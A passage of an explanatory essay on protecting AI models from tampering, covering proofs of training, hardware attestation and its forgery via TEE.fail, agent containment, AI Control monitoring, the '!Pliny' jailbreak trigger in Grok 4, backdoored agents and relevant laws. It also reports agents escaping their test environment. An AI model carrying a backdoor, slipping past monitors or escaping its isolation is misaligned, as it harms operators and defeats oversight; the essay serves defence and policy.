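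The auditor in these schemes sees the data and the weights, which most companies treat as secrets. A zero-knowledge proof would show that the developer followed the procedure without revealing either. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 65,000 steps would take nearly two years, and large language models have thousands of times as many weights.

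Storage is another obstacle. *AI Integrity* suggests keeping a snapshot at every training step but warns that this would create a major bottleneck. For a model with 13 billion weights, one snapshot of the weights alone takes 26 gigabytes. Training on 260 billion tokens in steps of 4 million would produce 65,000 snapshots, or about 1.7 million gigabytes. Keeping fewer snapshots saves space but makes the verifier repeat longer stretches of training.

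None of this would have exposed the poisoned documents in the truck company's model. The developer declared the data that contained them and trained on it exactly as described, so the proof would be valid. Proof of training mainly defends against a dishonest developer or contractor, or an insider who changes the weights midway through training. It also helps against outsiders who publish poisoned text, by giving an auditor a reliable copy of the training data to search.

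### Checking which model is running

Some attackers break into the computers that serve a model to users and replace it there, leaving the published copy unaltered. Banerjee calls this a model swap and notes that it gets around every protection on the training data. *AI Integrity* recommends regularly comparing the running model's hash with the approved one, ideally using hardware that an intruder can't control. More than one person should have to approve any replacement before it goes into service.

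Hardware attestation lets a customer check that a model on someone else's computer is an approved version. The computer's chip contains a private key that the chip's manufacturer installed. When the machine starts, protected hardware hashes the software as it loads, and this software then hashes the model's weights. The customer sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the hashes. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. If the hashes match the approved versions, the customer sends data to the machine.

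Attestation could reveal a swap even if the cloud company's own administrator made it. Zhu, Yin and colleagues found in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) that the protected mode of NVIDIA's H100 data-centre chips slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%, and large models hardly at all. Apple already uses attestation for its cloud AI service, where a phone sends data only to servers that can show they run publicly listed software.

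Attestation also requires trust in the chip. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems and could forge attestation reports, including reports that an NVIDIA GPU was running in protected mode. The attack requires physical access to the server, which most intruders lack but a dishonest data centre employee could have. Even a genuine report can't show whether the model already had a backdoor when it was approved.

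### Limiting what a tampered agent can do

If every earlier check has failed, the damage a model can do depends largely on what its operator lets it do. Zeng and colleagues advise operators not to give an agent access to passwords, sensitive files or production systems unless it needs them. Operators should also log the agent's commands, file changes and network connections, and have a person approve important actions.

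The truck company could let its ordering agent read the stock list and place up to 40 orders a day, of up to $500 each, with 20 approved suppliers. The agent would run in an isolated environment that holds no other company data, and its network connection would reach only those suppliers. A person would have to approve anything outside these limits.

These restrictions would probably stop the payload in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues. The agent might still issue the command to download the attacker's program, but the network would block the connection. The log would show the attempt, which might lead the company to discover the backdoor. The restrictions work whatever caused the bad action, so they also help against prompt injection and ordinary mistakes. As Rescorla (2026) warns in an introduction to AI security for policymakers, AI systems can misbehave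 badly without any attacker, so the restrictions are worth having even if planted backdoors are rare.

The agent could still do harm within its limits. It could waste up to $20,000 a day on parts nobody needs, or order brake pads that don't fit. If a supplier was working with the attacker, the agent could leak confidential information in the notes on an order. A coding agent is harder to restrict, because its job is to change the company's software. It could add a subtle flaw that passes review and does damage later, on computers with none of these restrictions.

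Approving 200 actions a day at 30 seconds each takes a person 100 minutes, and someone who has seen thousands of harmless requests may stop reading them closely. The operator can reserve human approval for actions that could do serious damage or would be hard to undo, and have a second model check the rest. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of arrangement with GPT-4 trying to slip backdoors into code. Checks by a weaker but trusted model, combined with a small amount of human review, caught far more of the attempts than simple baselines did. An attacker who knew exactly how the checks worked might get more backdoors past them.

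Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July. Those agents were much better at hacking than a small open-weight model with a seven-token payload, but agents that can look for flaws in their isolation are becoming common.

Containment doesn't help when the harm lies in the model's answer. If a reconnaissance model reports that a road is empty when a convoy is on it, restricting the model's network connection won't reveal the convoy, but a second source might. *AI Integrity* suggests that governments buy models from several developers and have them check one another's work. This defends well against an insider at one company, but less well against poisoned web pages that all the companies may have collected.

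### What laws and official guidance ask for

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, two other American agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, voluntary joint guidance on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. It recommends many of the measures above, including buying data from reliable sources, recording its provenance, checking hashes when storing or moving it, and signing approved changes. It also covers the lapsed-domain and Wikipedia attacks described earlier.

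The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is also advisory. It gives organisations shared names for attacks and summarises the defences against each one and their limits. A buyer could use it to ask a supplier precise questions, but it offers no certification that a model is free of backdoors.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to make them resilient to outsiders who try to change how the systems behave. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and tampered pretrained components. High-risk systems include software that judges whether people are creditworthy, so the duty would cover a bank's loan model like the one in the Goldwasser example. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August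 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as the *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The words "where appropriate" leave much to technical standards and regulators' judgement. The Act also exempts systems that are only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same system for civilian use too, it has to comply for that use.

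California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some AI developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. They must follow the framework, and face a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

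The law covers what happens after someone has altered a model in much less detail. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but unauthorised modification of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A developer that found a backdoor before it hurt anyone would usually not have to report it on that ground. Other developers might never hear of the method, and official counts would leave out cases that companies caught in time.

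### Integrity, theft and the cost of assurance

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) gave developers a detailed framework for preventing theft, with five levels of security. Banerjee argues that integrity has received far less attention and has no equivalent framework. A company could prevent all theft and still train its models on poisoned data. Schneier on Security's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (2025) similarly argues that trust in agents that act for people will have to depend on integrity.

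Tampering has been neglected compared with theft, but some protections cover both. Strict access controls and checks on employees keep out saboteurs as well as thieves, and California's law refers to both unauthorised modification and unauthorised transfer. The largest gaps are in defending against attacks that require no break-in, such as poisoned web pages, and in proving to a customer that nobody altered the model before release.

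Banerjee's evidence that such attacks are already happening is also mixed. It concerns Pliny the Liberator, who publishes prompts that get around models' refusals. So many of these prompts appeared on the social network X that Grok 4, which was trained on posts from X, reportedly dropped its safeguards when a user typed "!Pliny". Banerjee calls this inadvertent. The later *AI Integrity* describes a deliberate attack, in which Pliny backdoored DeepSeek-R1 by placing text in public code repositories, but its source for this is an article that Pliny co-wrote. The Grok case is a plausible example of public text creating a trigger by accident, but neither case is a confirmed example of an outsider planting a backdoor on purpose.

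Banerjee also acknowledges that a backdoor triggered by a common condition would probably be found in testing, while one triggered by an obscure phrase would affect few people. In a second essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) argues that defenders have structural advantages. Banerjee's earlier decision to give direct changes to weights a low priority now looks too optimistic. Banerjee reasoned that deleting weights or adding random noise leaves obvious signs, but Zeng and colleagues later showed that an attacker can instead rewrite a few neurons with little effect on benchmark scores.

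The most ambitious proposal for government action is Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It calls for a new AI Security Office with $250 million for a pilot project. Red teams would try to poison the data of leading AI companies and get into their systems, while blue teams tried to stop them. About $185 million would be awarded in contracts within 60 days. If the pilot succeeded, Congress could expand it into a programme costing billions.

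Attackers and defenders would work on real developers' systems, which is rare in public experiments. Miyazono says that TrojAI addressed exactly the right problem but was too small and too far removed from the leading companies. That fits TrojAI's record of testing only fairly small language models. Existing scanners can find some simple backdoors, however, so the claim that no strategies exist for detecting or preventing these attacks goes too far. The timetable is also doubtful, because the red teams would start poisoning data on day 60 and demonstrate the effect on released models by day 180. That leaves four months for a developer to collect the text, train on it and release the result.

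*AI Integrity* acknowledges that many of its measures for greater assurance would significantly reduce developers' productivity, and that companies therefore avoid them. One of these measures is to divide the work on data filters so that no insider understands the whole system. The paper says this could make the filters worse and concentrate power in the few people who do understand it.

Secrecy can also make integrity harder to check. A developer has good reason to hide its filters, since an attacker who knows them can write text that gets through. But an outside auditor can't check the training data without seeing the data and what the filters removed. A company worried about theft also won't give customers the white-box access that helps them inspect a model. Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, disputes that protecting weights from theft will become more important,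 citing failed attempts to control Unix source code, cryptography and copied music. If he is right, integrity will matter more, because people will run many copies that the original developer never supplied.

Theft prevention matters to open-weight developers only before they release a model, but copies can still be tampered with afterwards. Developers can't prevent that tampering, and a law that held them responsible for every altered copy would discourage them from publishing their weights. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, on policy for advanced open-weight models, argues for securing open innovation without restricting it. *AI Integrity* limits its proposals to the most advanced developers to spare smaller ones the expense. That limit is reasonable for audited training runs, which few small teams could afford, but it leaves out the volunteers who compress and modify models, even though many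 people download their copies.

The measures that take little effort make the most sense for these volunteers. Signing a model takes minutes, safetensors is free to use, and naming the base model takes one line. A model library could sign models automatically at upload and refuse new pickle files when a safer format would work, so that the library did most of the work instead of thousands of unpaid contributors.
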